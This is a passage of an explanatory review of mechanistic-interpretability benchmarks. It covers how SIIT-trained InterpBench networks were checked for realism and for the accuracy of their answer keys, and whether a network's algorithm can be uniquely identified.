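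*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses SIIT to train networks with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions on the same compiled program. The networks are meant to share one high-level algorithm but implement it differently.

The program can still provide a correct description of each node's role. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses such descriptions to test whether language models can explain circuits. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components, about two per circuit, and takes each component's role from the RASP source. If a language model said that the first MLP in frac_prevs marks the x's, its explanation would match the program. If it also explained how individual neurons produce the mark, that part could not be checked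 against the program.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that future versions of SIIT could assign variables to particular directions within a node's output. Researchers could then score methods that look for those directions, such as sparse autoencoders. But the researchers would be choosing where each variable is stored, so the benchmark could no longer test how well a method works on encodings that gradient descent finds without that constraint.

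## Checking forced networks for realism and for truth

SIIT is meant to produce networks that both resemble ordinarily trained ones and follow their stated algorithm. Gupta and colleagues checked both properties, and other researchers have since run their own tests on the InterpBench networks.

To check realism, Gupta and colleagues compared compiled networks, IIT networks, SIIT networks and ordinarily trained networks on the same tasks. All had the architecture Tracr produced for the task, and each compiled head corresponded to the head in the same place. This makes the comparison fairer, because extra connections would give ACDC more chances to make mistakes. But the benchmark networks have extra heads, smaller heads and a random assignment of compiled heads, so the realism results come from similar networks rather than the benchmark networks themselves.

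### Similar weights

The first comparison uses a single weight matrix, the output matrix of the first MLP, in networks for frac_prevs. Gupta and colleagues sorted each network's weights into a histogram and measured how much the histograms differed using the KL divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of the two networks' weights that fall into bin $i$. Identical histograms give 0. The value becomes large if one network has many weights in a range where the other has almost none. For example, take just two bins, "close to zero" and "everything else". If an ordinary network has 20% of its weights close to zero and a compiled one has 99%, the divergence is about 3.2. If the second network has 25% close to zero, it is less than 0.01.

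The table shows the results, along with those of a second comparison, which concerns ablation.

| Compared with ordinarily trained networks | Tracr | SIIT | IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between weight histograms, one task (0 is identical) | 6.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between accuracies under ablation, five tasks (1 is the maximum) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

On the first measure, SIIT removes almost all of the difference between compiled and ordinary weights. This is unsurprising. The compiled network does badly because most of its weights are exactly zero, which won't happen in a network trained from random weights by gradient descent, whichever algorithm it learns.

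A histogram also ignores where each weight is. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would ruin the network but leave the histogram unchanged. Rotating the residual stream of a compiled network would spread its few non-zero weights over whole matrices, which would greatly change the histogram without changing the computation. Such a rotation could probably lower Tracr's 6.87 considerably without making the network any more realistic for a method that is unaffected by rotation.

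The weight histograms of IIT and SIIT networks differ by only 0.04, even though nodes outside the circuit affect the answers of IIT networks and hardly affect those of SIIT networks. SIIT was designed to create this difference, but the histograms don't show it. They could also fail to show a difference between algorithms. For example, an ordinary network might compute frac_prevs by averaging first and then selecting, while the forced one marks each x first, and both could have the same spread of weights.

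Descriptions of InterpBench sometimes go further than this evidence supports. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* describes the networks' weight distributions and activations as close to those of naturally trained transformers. The histograms cover one matrix for one task and don't show activations.

### Similar responses to ablation

The second comparison is more relevant to circuit discovery. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on each network at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they mean-ablated the nodes ACDC had rejected and measured the accuracy of what was left. They then calculated how closely the forced networks' accuracy curves matched those of the ordinary networks. SIIT networks matched them clearly better than compiled ones did on average over five tasks, as the table shows, and also in a comparison of 11 randomly selected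 tasks.

A correlation reflects only the shape of the curves. If an ordinary network's accuracy falls from 100% to 90% to 80% while a forced network's falls from 60% to 50% to 40%, the correlation is a perfect 1. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing average accuracy over all thresholds on the 16 main tasks, and SIIT and ordinary networks were again the most alike. Some correlation is also likely even between very different networks, because almost any network gets worse as more of it is removed. This may account for part of Tracr's 0.57.

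The comparison also needs a baseline, the correlation between two ordinary networks that started from different random weights. If that correlation were about 0.80, SIIT networks would be as realistic as this test can detect, but if it were 0.98, a substantial gap would remain.

IIT networks did slightly better than SIIT networks on both measures. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the higher correlation comes from the nodes that IIT leaves unconstrained. If so, the extra penalty that makes SIIT's answer key more accurate also makes its networks a little less realistic. But they consider the differences too small to support a substantial claim, which seems right because one measure covers a single task and the other covers five.

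Gupta and colleagues also compared how well ACDC recovers the known circuits in compiled and SIIT networks. It identified the circuit's nodes at least as well in the compiled network as in the SIIT network on almost all tasks, and its edges at least as well on all but five. Compiled networks therefore tend to make ACDC look more accurate than it is, and SIIT networks reduce this effect somewhat.

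### Remaining differences from language models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* points out that SIIT networks inherit Tracr's lack of normalization layers. This changes the effect of ablating a node. In simplified form, normalization divides the residual stream by its length before each component reads it. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), where the first number matters for the task and the second comes from an unrelated node. The length is 5, so the next component reads the first number as 0.6. Ablating the unrelated node changes the stream to (3, 0) and its length to 3, so the component now reads the first number as 1. In a typical language model, ablating one node can therefore disturb the signals of all the others, a complication that InterpBench networks lack.

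SIIT networks also have more concentrated circuits than those found in language models. Gupta and colleagues tested the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by swapping nodes on 10,000 examples. On a scale where 1 means that every swap changed the answer, the average effect was 0.028 for nodes in the circuit and 0.009 for nodes outside it. Some outside nodes had larger effects than some circuit nodes. These averages exclude the first MLP, which had an effect of 0.999 but was not examined in the original study of the circuit. In the SIIT network for IOI, circuit nodes had effects between 0.48 and 1, and no outside node exceeded 0.001.

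This contrast may come partly from errors in the hand-found circuit and partly from the SIIT network assigning each step to an entire layer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may also be more spread out or more redundant. Either would make a circuit harder to find, and SIIT discourages both.

An independent comparison also found that InterpBench is the easier setting. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran four circuit-discovery methods on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models. It then checked, for pairs of equal-sized circuits, whether the one with the better faithfulness score also reproduced more of the full network's behaviour on new inputs.

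| Replacement used in the faithfulness score | Worse circuit preferred, InterpBench | Worse circuit preferred, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Values from another input | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Mean | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The two groups differ in their tasks and sizes as well as their training, so SIIT may not be the cause. But a scoring procedure that looks fairly dependable on InterpBench can evidently be much less dependable on a language model.

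### Replacing one outside node at a time

The answer key is true only if the circuit nodes behave as the algorithm requires and the outside nodes don't affect the answer. Training to 100% IIA had secured the first condition. To check the second, Gupta and colleagues measured each node's effect, the share of cases in which replacing its output changes the answer. In the two regression tasks among the 16 main tasks, where answers are numbers on a continuous scale, they counted a change only if the answer moved by 0.05 or more.

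Interchange interventions on outside nodes often changed the answer in IIT networks, which confirms that IIT alone does not produce a reliable key. The effects were much smaller in SIIT networks, at most 9% on frac_prevs, 4% on a task that extracts the unique tokens from a string, and 1% on every other task. Mean ablation, which the networks had not encountered in training, gave the same maximum effects.

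However, circuit nodes do not always have much larger effects than nodes outside the circuit. On the unique-tokens task, the weakest circuit node had an effect of only 13%. On a task that copies the input, swapping one circuit node almost never changed the answer. A method that left this node out would describe the network correctly but still get a lower score.

Zero ablation gave worse results. On eight of the 16 tasks, zeroing a single outside node never changed the answer, but on the other eight, zeroing the most influential outside node changed between 1.3% and 100% of the answers. The worst case was the second regression task, which subtracts the fraction of closing parentheses so far from the fraction of opening ones. For half of the outside nodes in that task, zeroing the node changed at least 75% of the answers.

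For seven of the tasks, the table gives the largest effect of any single outside node, then the accuracy that remained when Gupta and colleagues ablated all the outside nodes together.

| Task | One node swapped: largest effect | One node zeroed: largest effect | All mean-ablated: accuracy | All zeroed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frac_prevs | 9% | 42.8% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Opening minus closing parentheses | 0% | 100% | 52.5% | 24.8% |
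| Copying the input | 1% | 0% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Removing consecutive duplicates | 0% | 6.7% | 82.9% | 52.7% |
| Extracting unique tokens | 4% | 10.7% | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| Detecting spam words | 0% | 10.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Classifying tokens by emoji | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

### Replacing all the outside nodes together

Mean-ablating every node outside the circuit left accuracies between 63% and 100% on the 14 classification tasks, and half of these networks stayed above 90%. The regression networks did worst, at 0% and 52.5%.

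Copying the input is a striking case, because the network lost more than a third of its accuracy although no outside node had an effect above 1% on its own. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* gives a formula for such combined effects. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the effects of replacing the signals on two edges separately and $\delta_{12}$ is the effect of replacing both, their interaction is

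$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

The same definition applies to nodes. In the backup network from the 3x + 2 example, each copy has an effect of 0 on its own and the two have a joint effect of 3, so their interaction is 3. The paper also shows that if two small changes, $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$, reach the same input of a later component, their interaction is approximately $\Delta m_1^\top Q\,\Delta m_2$, where $Q$ contains the second derivatives of the task's loss with respect to that input. This interaction comes from the curvature of the later computation, which testing one node at a time does not measure.

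Small effects can also add up even when nodes don't interact. If eight outside nodes each shift an answer by 0.03 in the same direction, each passes a test on its own with a tolerance of 0.05, but together they shift the answer by 0.24.

On frac_prevs, joint mean ablation left none of the answers within 0.05 of the original. Gupta and colleagues point out that most answers were not far off, with 28.9% within 0.1, 84.1% within 0.25 and 98.9% within 0.5. But the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1, so these tolerances are very wide. A network that ignored its input and always answered 1/2 would be within 0.5 every time.

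Constant answers also do well at the smaller tolerances. The table compares the ablated network with the best of three constant answers at each tolerance, assuming that inputs have five tokens and a quarter of all tokens are x's.

| Allowed distance | Ablated frac_prevs network | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.9% | 46% (always 0) |
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 88% (always 1/4) |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 100% (always 1/2) |

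The first two constant scores depend on the assumed inputs, but the last holds for any data. The tolerance figures are therefore no evidence that the circuit nodes can compute the fraction on their own.

They don't prove the opposite either. If the errors were random, some answers should have stayed within 0.05 by chance. None did, which suggests a systematic distortion, such as a shift of most answers in one direction. In that case, the circuit might still track the fraction correctly but output it on the wrong scale. Checking whether the ablated answers rise and fall with the correct ones would help settle the question.

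### Are unnatural activations to blame?

Gupta and colleagues reply that ablating many nodes at once can easily push a network's activations off-distribution, into states that no input produces, and that this also happens in ordinary models.

This defence is reasonable for zero ablation. SIIT allows nodes outside the circuit to contribute constants, and zeroing such a node can break the network even though a constant carries no information about the input. Zero ablation can also miss nodes that clearly matter. On the spam task, zeroing the circuit node never changed the answer, although swapping it always did. Zeroing one of the nodes outside the circuit changed 10% of the answers.

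Gupta and colleagues looked for such constants by measuring the size and variation of the outside nodes' outputs. They report that most outside nodes with a large zero-ablation effect have small outputs that vary little. Their example, an attention head in the last layer of the frac_prevs network, fits this description less clearly, because its average output size is 1.51 with a spread of 0.55, more than a third of the average. They also mention an MLP in a word-counting network whose role they do not understand well.

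The defence is weaker for mean ablation. If every outside node were constant, its mean would equal its usual output, so mean ablation would change nothing and the activations would stay on-distribution however many nodes were ablated. But accuracy fell on 14 of the 16 tasks, so the outside nodes must vary in a way that affects the rest of the network.

Some of that variation could be harmless. For example, an outside node might output a value that depends only on position, and so carry no information about which tokens are x's. Swapping its values between inputs at the same position would change nothing, but averaging over positions as well as inputs would replace them all with a single value.

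The comparison with ordinary models only weakly supports the defence. When a circuit proposed for a language model fails under joint ablation, researchers count that as evidence against the circuit, and the same standard should apply to a circuit that training was supposed to impose. A network can pass this test. A compiled network does, because its idle nodes always output zeros, so replacing those outputs with zeros or with their mean changes nothing.

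The results for the 16 main networks leave real doubt about whether the circuits are complete, even though unnatural activations may well explain how the failures occur. If a circuit did not depend on the nodes outside it, their values would not affect it, whether natural or not.

### Later checks by other researchers

A fairer test replaces all the nodes outside the circuit at once with values that real inputs produce. Geng and colleagues ran this test on ten InterpBench networks. They kept the circuit nodes, took the values of all other nodes from a different input, and compared the answers with those of the intact network. Between 97.33% and 100% of the answers matched, depending on the task.

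This is good evidence for the answer keys of those ten networks, because most wrong circuits did far worse. Geng and colleagues also built circuits of the same size by randomly replacing half of the connections. On nine of the ten tasks, these agreed with the intact network on only 3% to 21% of answers. On the tenth, where the official circuit scored 97.33%, even circuits with three-quarters of their connections replaced scored about 90%, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that a circuit is correct.

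The result does not show whether the 16 main networks would pass, since none of the ten is among them. All ten come from the later group, which Gupta and colleagues trained by swapping random subsets of outside nodes. That swapping is close to what Geng and colleagues tested, so the later procedure seems to have achieved its aim. The 16 main networks did poorly under mean ablation, which is a reason to test them too.

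Even the later keys may omit small contributions. On nine of the ten tasks, EAP-IG found circuits that were the same size as the official circuit but matched the intact network slightly more often on average. The largest difference was about 2.5 percentage points. One likely reason is that the official circuits, as Geng and colleagues ran them, include every outgoing connection of each circuit node. Some of these connections probably do nothing, so a circuit of the same size can replace them with others that make small contributions.

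Zero ablation still gives unreliable results on the later networks. Geng and colleagues compared the official circuits with altered ones in 1,769 pairs. When the replacement values came from other inputs, the faithfulness score ranked the altered circuit higher in 50 pairs where it was worse at reproducing the network's answers. This number rose to 84 when the replacement values were means and 539 when they were zeros. These results support Gupta and colleagues' view that zero ablation is a poor test of whether a circuit is true. However, Geng and colleagues judged which circuit was better by swapping in values from other inputs, the kind of intervention SIIT trains on, so their standard somewhat favours that kind of replacement.

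Reusing the benchmark has exposed other problems. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* tried to extend it with 30 more programs, and most of the failures were networks that did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. The paper also found that one of the networks released with InterpBench was defective. Another 48 had the same circuits as eight others after a standard simplification, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests.

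Training can also take a lot of computing time. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark for interpretability methods, includes its own SIIT network for IOI. MIB's network is no larger than the one in InterpBench, but it took 70 hours to train on a single high-end graphics processor.

### Limits of the answer key

All of this evidence concerns whole attention heads and MLPs, the level at which SIIT trains its networks. When Gupta and colleagues score a method that distinguishes between a head's inputs, they merge those inputs and count the entire head as part of the circuit.

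The list of edges is also less certain than the list of nodes. Training tests some edges indirectly. If the first MLP in a frac_prevs network also influenced the answer directly, swapping only the second-layer head would leave part of the old answer in place, and the IIT loss would penalise this. But the checks described above keep or replace a node's entire output, so they don't test whether the listed edges are sufficient.

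When Geng and colleagues converted InterpBench's circuits into sets of edges, copying only the listed edges could leave out signals that the circuit nodes normally send. To reproduce the original node-level computation exactly, they had to keep every outgoing edge of every circuit node, which in one network increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. Many of the added edges may not affect the answer, but the agreement of 97% or more applies to the larger set. Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models that keeping the extra edges can make an edge list look far more accurate than it is.

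The key is also reliable only for inputs like those used in training, and even among those it can be wrong on rare ones. If a quarter of all tokens are x's, only about 1 in 1,000 five-token inputs consists entirely of x's, so a training set of 20,000 random inputs would contain about 20 of them. An outside node that affected the answer only on such inputs would add very little to the strictness loss, and a validation set of 4,000 inputs might not reveal it.

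A similar limit applies inside the network. SIIT trains only on values that nodes produce on real inputs, whereas mean ablation, zero ablation and EAP-IG can all involve values that no input produces. A method that relies on such values may detect that an outside node has an influence, even if that influence never appears under the swaps used in training. To check whether the influence is real, a tester would have to replace that node's value with one of the same kind and measure the effect directly.

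## Whether a network has a single true algorithm

If a network has more than one correct description, a method can give a correct answer and still be marked wrong, even when the answer key is accurate. Testers who use either kind of benchmark assume there is only one correct description. Those who use an ordinarily trained network assume careful analysis will converge on its algorithm, and those who use a forced network assume a good method will find the algorithm they chose.

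A network's weights determine every addition and multiplication it performs, so there is nothing to dispute at that level. Researchers can disagree about how to summarise this arithmetic as a few variables and which nodes hold them. Two summaries can differ without conflicting, since one may be more detailed than the other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

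### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check a large share of the possible explanations. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways.

One search started from circuits, testing every possible subnetwork with all other parts removed and keeping those that made no mistakes. It then looked for ways to label every neuron in each of these circuits with a logic gate that matched the neuron's activations. The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

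The other search started from algorithms. Of the 56 formulas for XOR within the depth they allowed, they tested two by trying to match each formula's steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 different matches with perfect IIA, including at least one for each formula.

A five-neuron network, simpler than theirs, shows how two algorithms can both pass. Its inputs $p$ and $q$ are 0 or 1. The first layer computes

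$$x_1 = \text{ReLU}(p-q), \qquad x_2 = \text{ReLU}(q-p), \qquad w = \text{ReLU}(p+q-1)$$

and the second layer computes $o = x_1 + x_2 + w$ and $n = w$. The network answers "true" if $o - n$ is greater than 1/2.

| $p, q$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $w$ | $o$ | $n$ | $o-n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

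One explanation is that the network checks whether at least one input is true ($o$) and whether both are ($n$), and outputs "true" if only the first check succeeds. Another is that it checks whether only $p$ is true ($x_1$) and whether only $q$ is true ($x_2$), and outputs "true" if either check succeeds.

Both explanations have perfect IIA. For the first, with 0, 0 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, swapping $o$ gives the network $o = 1$ and $n = 0$. It answers "true", as the algorithm requires. For the second, with 1, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, swapping $x_1$ gives $o = 2$ and $n = 1$. The network again answers "true", as the second algorithm requires. All the other swaps match too.

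Testing circuits on their own doesn't single out one circuit either. The neuron $w$ adds the same amount to $o$ and $n$, so its contributions cancel. The network is right on every input whether $w$ keeps both of its outgoing connections, loses both, or keeps only the one to $n$, so three circuits are perfect.

The strict test from SIIT does separate the two explanations. The first fails because it places $x_1$ outside the circuit, yet replacing the value of $x_1$ on 0, 0 with its value on 1, 0 changes the answer to "true". In the second, $o$ and $n$ together carry out the final step and only $w$ is outside the circuit. This explanation passes because replacing $w$ never changes the answer.

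Some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore come from lenient criteria. They point out that IIA does not fully implement causal abstraction, which also requires a causal reason for leaving a component out. Some of their 85 circuits may also be other circuits in the set with unneeded connections added. These problems may make the totals too high, but Méloux and colleagues also left out many candidates, such as gates spread over several neurons, so the totals are poor estimates of how many really different explanations a network has.

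They then repeated the search on networks trained to compute logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

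Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because learning more gates leaves a network less spare capacity. If that is the reason, a benchmark network much larger than its task requires will be more ambiguous than one just large enough. InterpBench adds spare heads, so it relies on the strictness loss to keep them from supporting rival explanations.

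### When any alignment map is allowed

In these searches, each variable had its own neurons. Networks trained by gradient descent usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and convert the result back. The conversion, called an alignment map, must be invertible. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a map that makes the network match a proposed algorithm. Its original version allows only rotations.

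Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Each layer has activations that lead to every possible output.
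- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations always identify the input. The map can therefore compute the value a variable should have on that input and store it in one coordinate, while the spare coordinates keep the rest of the information. After a swap, the conversion back can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

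Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of a task called hierarchical equality. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm sets $b_1$ to 1 if the first pair matches, sets $b_2$ to 1 if the second pair matches, and answers 1 if $b_1 = b_2$. Another system stores whether the first pair matches in $d_1$ but never uses it. It computes the answer directly from all four objects, stores it in $d_2$, and outputs $d_2$.

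An invertible map makes the second system look like the first. It sets $b_1 = d_1$, and sets $b_2$ to 1 if $d_1 = d_2$ and to 0 otherwise. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$, which the map converts to $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$. An experimenter then replaces $b_1$ with 0, taken from an input whose first pair doesn't match. Converting back gives $d_1 = 0$, and $d_2 = 1$ because $b_1$ and $b_2$ are now equal. The output changes from 0 to 1, as the obvious algorithm requires.

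Replacing $d_1$ itself would have changed nothing. The output changed because the conversion back wrote a new answer into $d_2$. The map, rather than the system under study, compared the two pairs.

Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn such maps in practice. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations fitted the obvious algorithm much less well in the last layer of a small three-layer network, but flexible non-linear maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached an IIA above 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

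The experiments on language models used the IOI task and an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the two names. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA even on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption. A perfect score with a flexible map is therefore almost no evidence that a network follows an algorithm.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. One algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object before computing the answer, and even the non-linear maps reached an IIA of only about 50% for it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps were still not flexible enough. The learned map also failed when the IOI test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in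 such analyses, though their other maps did work on unseen test data.

Another remedy is to restrict the map, for instance to a linear one. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the fit of linear maps roughly followed the model's progress on the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map fitted almost perfectly throughout training. This makes linear maps look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. A linear map may also miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly.

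Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, they can link causally unrelated features so that the features together imitate a variable in the proposed algorithm. In its experiments, one somewhat more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Researchers who restrict themselves to linear maps therefore still need to check that the network actually uses the path the map found.

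### Evidence from larger networks

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can check whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the circuits they extracted for rare and common tokens did not reflect different mechanisms, because edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. Their tests might have missed a real difference, so they also built networks that contained one.

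They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network has to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other it has to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained networks used different components for the two rules. The same circuit-discovery procedure then found circuits that differed in both their edges and their function. The tests can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but they could still miss specialisation that is slight or that occurs inside a component.

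He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims about a mechanism a limited number of experiments can establish. They define a distance $D^*$, which measures how much information one trial gives, on average, for telling the actual mechanism apart from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, the expected number of trials is at least

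$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of making a false claim. With a risk of 5% and a $D^*$ of 0.01, this comes to about 300 trials.

They illustrate the zero case with two systems of four units. One has feedback loops and the other is a simple chain, but both respond to inputs exactly the same way after a fixed delay. No experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that delay can tell them apart, but recording a single unit inside the system gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

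He, Wu and colleagues also measured circuit size, the smallest number of components whose activity must be copied from a source input for the network to reliably give that input's answer. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the circuit size was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

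On IOI, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture but different random seeds needed two. In each of those five models, only one pair was enough. So researchers can sometimes find a unique answer if they ask a narrow question and check every candidate. The answer still depends on how reliably the swap has to work. With a stricter threshold, some of the five models needed three heads.

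He, Wu and colleagues established 220 of the 223 claims they tested in seven larger language models. But a claim about the maximum size of a circuit means only that at least one set of that many components is enough. Establishing it does not identify the only circuit, let alone the only algorithm. To do that, researchers would have to specify the alternatives and show that every one of them fails.

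Formal methods have also exposed weaknesses in descriptions based on sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are simpler networks trained to imitate part of a model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the layer where GPT-2's sparse autoencoder did worst, the overlap score was 0.27, so the two lists shared about eight or nine features. After a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the lists shared about two.

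Ladner and Althoff also proved upper limits on how far the imitation can differ from the model on such rewordings. Retraining one sparse autoencoder lowered the limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in place. Part of the instability comes from the model itself, whose prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements. These results show that a description can change with the wording of the input, but not that the model has several algorithms. A benchmark that uses only one wording per example could therefore make an unstable description look reliable.

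### Building different algorithms for one task

If every network fitted every algorithm in every meaningful sense, forcing networks to follow different algorithms would make no detectable difference inside them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Of its six hand-written RASP algorithms, four sort the list and check the result, and two count to find repeated numbers. For each algorithm, SIIT produces 100 networks with various architectures and weights, and all 600 reach at least 96% accuracy.

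The paper compares the networks with a score called congruity, which does not require anyone to propose an algorithm. An experimenter makes altered versions of two networks, A and B, by changing parts that don't affect the answer. The experimenter then checks whether A's internal activity is more similar to that of A's altered version than to that of B, and does the same for B. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network's own altered version should be the closer match only about half the time. If this happens $s$ times in $n$ rounds of two comparisons, the score is

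$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

A score of 1 means this test cannot tell the networks apart, and a score of 0 can mean that each network always resembles its own altered version more.

Networks built from the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sorting and counting networks therefore differ in their activity, even though they give almost the same answers. The intermediate score among sorting algorithms suggests that being "the same algorithm" is partly a matter of degree.

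The experiment's design makes a clear result more likely, though. The networks in each set of 100 imitate the same compiled transformer, so SIIT pushes corresponding nodes to carry the same information. Networks that learned sorting by ordinary training might store that information less similarly. The paper found some support outside forced networks on the IOI task, where earlier research found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them.

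### How much a fixed alignment helps

SIIT networks avoid the worst of the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe. Their designers choose the alignment before training and swap each node's entire output, so no learned map can supply a step that the network itself doesn't compute. If such a network scores 100% IIA, its later layers must respond to the swapped values as the algorithm requires, at least on the inputs tested.

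The alignment also makes the claim more specific by assigning each variable its own part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without anyone knowing where the network represents each variable. In frac_prevs, the alignment also rules out the average-then-select network, which passes only if an experimenter may move is_x to another node.

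However, a perfect IIA shows only that the chosen algorithm fits under the chosen alignment, and another algorithm may fit under another alignment. In the five-neuron XOR network, a researcher who fixed the alignment in advance would have got a perfect score with $o$ and $n$ or with $x_1$ and $x_2$. The strict test, SIIA, ruled out $o$ and $n$, which is a good reason to require it as well as IIA.

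Even a network that passes a strict test can differ from the known algorithm within a node. For example, the first MLP in a frac_prevs network could mark the tokens that are *not* x, as long as later steps average those marks and subtract the result from 1. Swapping the MLP's whole output would have the same effect as if it marked the x tokens. A method that described the MLP as marking non-x tokens would be right about this network, but a scorer who compared its answer with the RASP program might count it as wrong.

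This matters least for methods that only return nodes, because the two ways of marking tokens use the same nodes. It matters more for methods that return edges, since several lists of edges can work about equally well, and most for methods that propose an algorithm or search for an alignment. Finding the chosen algorithm in a forced network proves little if the search would find any other algorithm there too. Testers could check this by searching the same network for a wrong algorithm, such as counting in a network built to sort, and by running the search on a network with random weights. A high score on either test would suggest that the alignment map is doing part of the computation.

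The compiler's record shows which program a compiled network's weights came from, but another program might describe those weights equally well, and a search with a flexible map could still return a wrong algorithm. Ordinarily trained networks have no such record, and the rival accounts of modular addition may partly be different descriptions of one computation.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

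Some researchers think an explanation of a network doesn't have to be unique. They consider it good if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it, even if another explanation does so equally well. Méloux and colleagues present this view as one possible response to their own findings. They give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

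Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues without giving up causal abstraction. An experimenter can use even a contorted alignment map to change one variable while leaving the others alone, and to predict the result. The three authors are therefore inclined to say that a network with such a map does implement the algorithm. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because people usually want to understand more than how a network handles inputs they have already examined. They also want to know how it will handle new inputs and what it will do after further training.

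They return to hierarchical equality to explain the difference. Suppose that a child who has solved the task with shapes and faces now sees arrows pointing up and down. If the child compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, the child only has to learn to recognise whether two arrows match. Someone who knows the algorithm can therefore predict that the child will succeed. There is no such basis for predicting success in a system that computes the answer directly from all four objects, even though a suitable map makes the same algorithm fit it.

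Testing for generalisation would eliminate many of the competing explanations in this section, including the IOI map that failed on new names. It would not distinguish between two explanations that make the same predictions in every case, but someone who only wants predictions would have no reason to choose between them.

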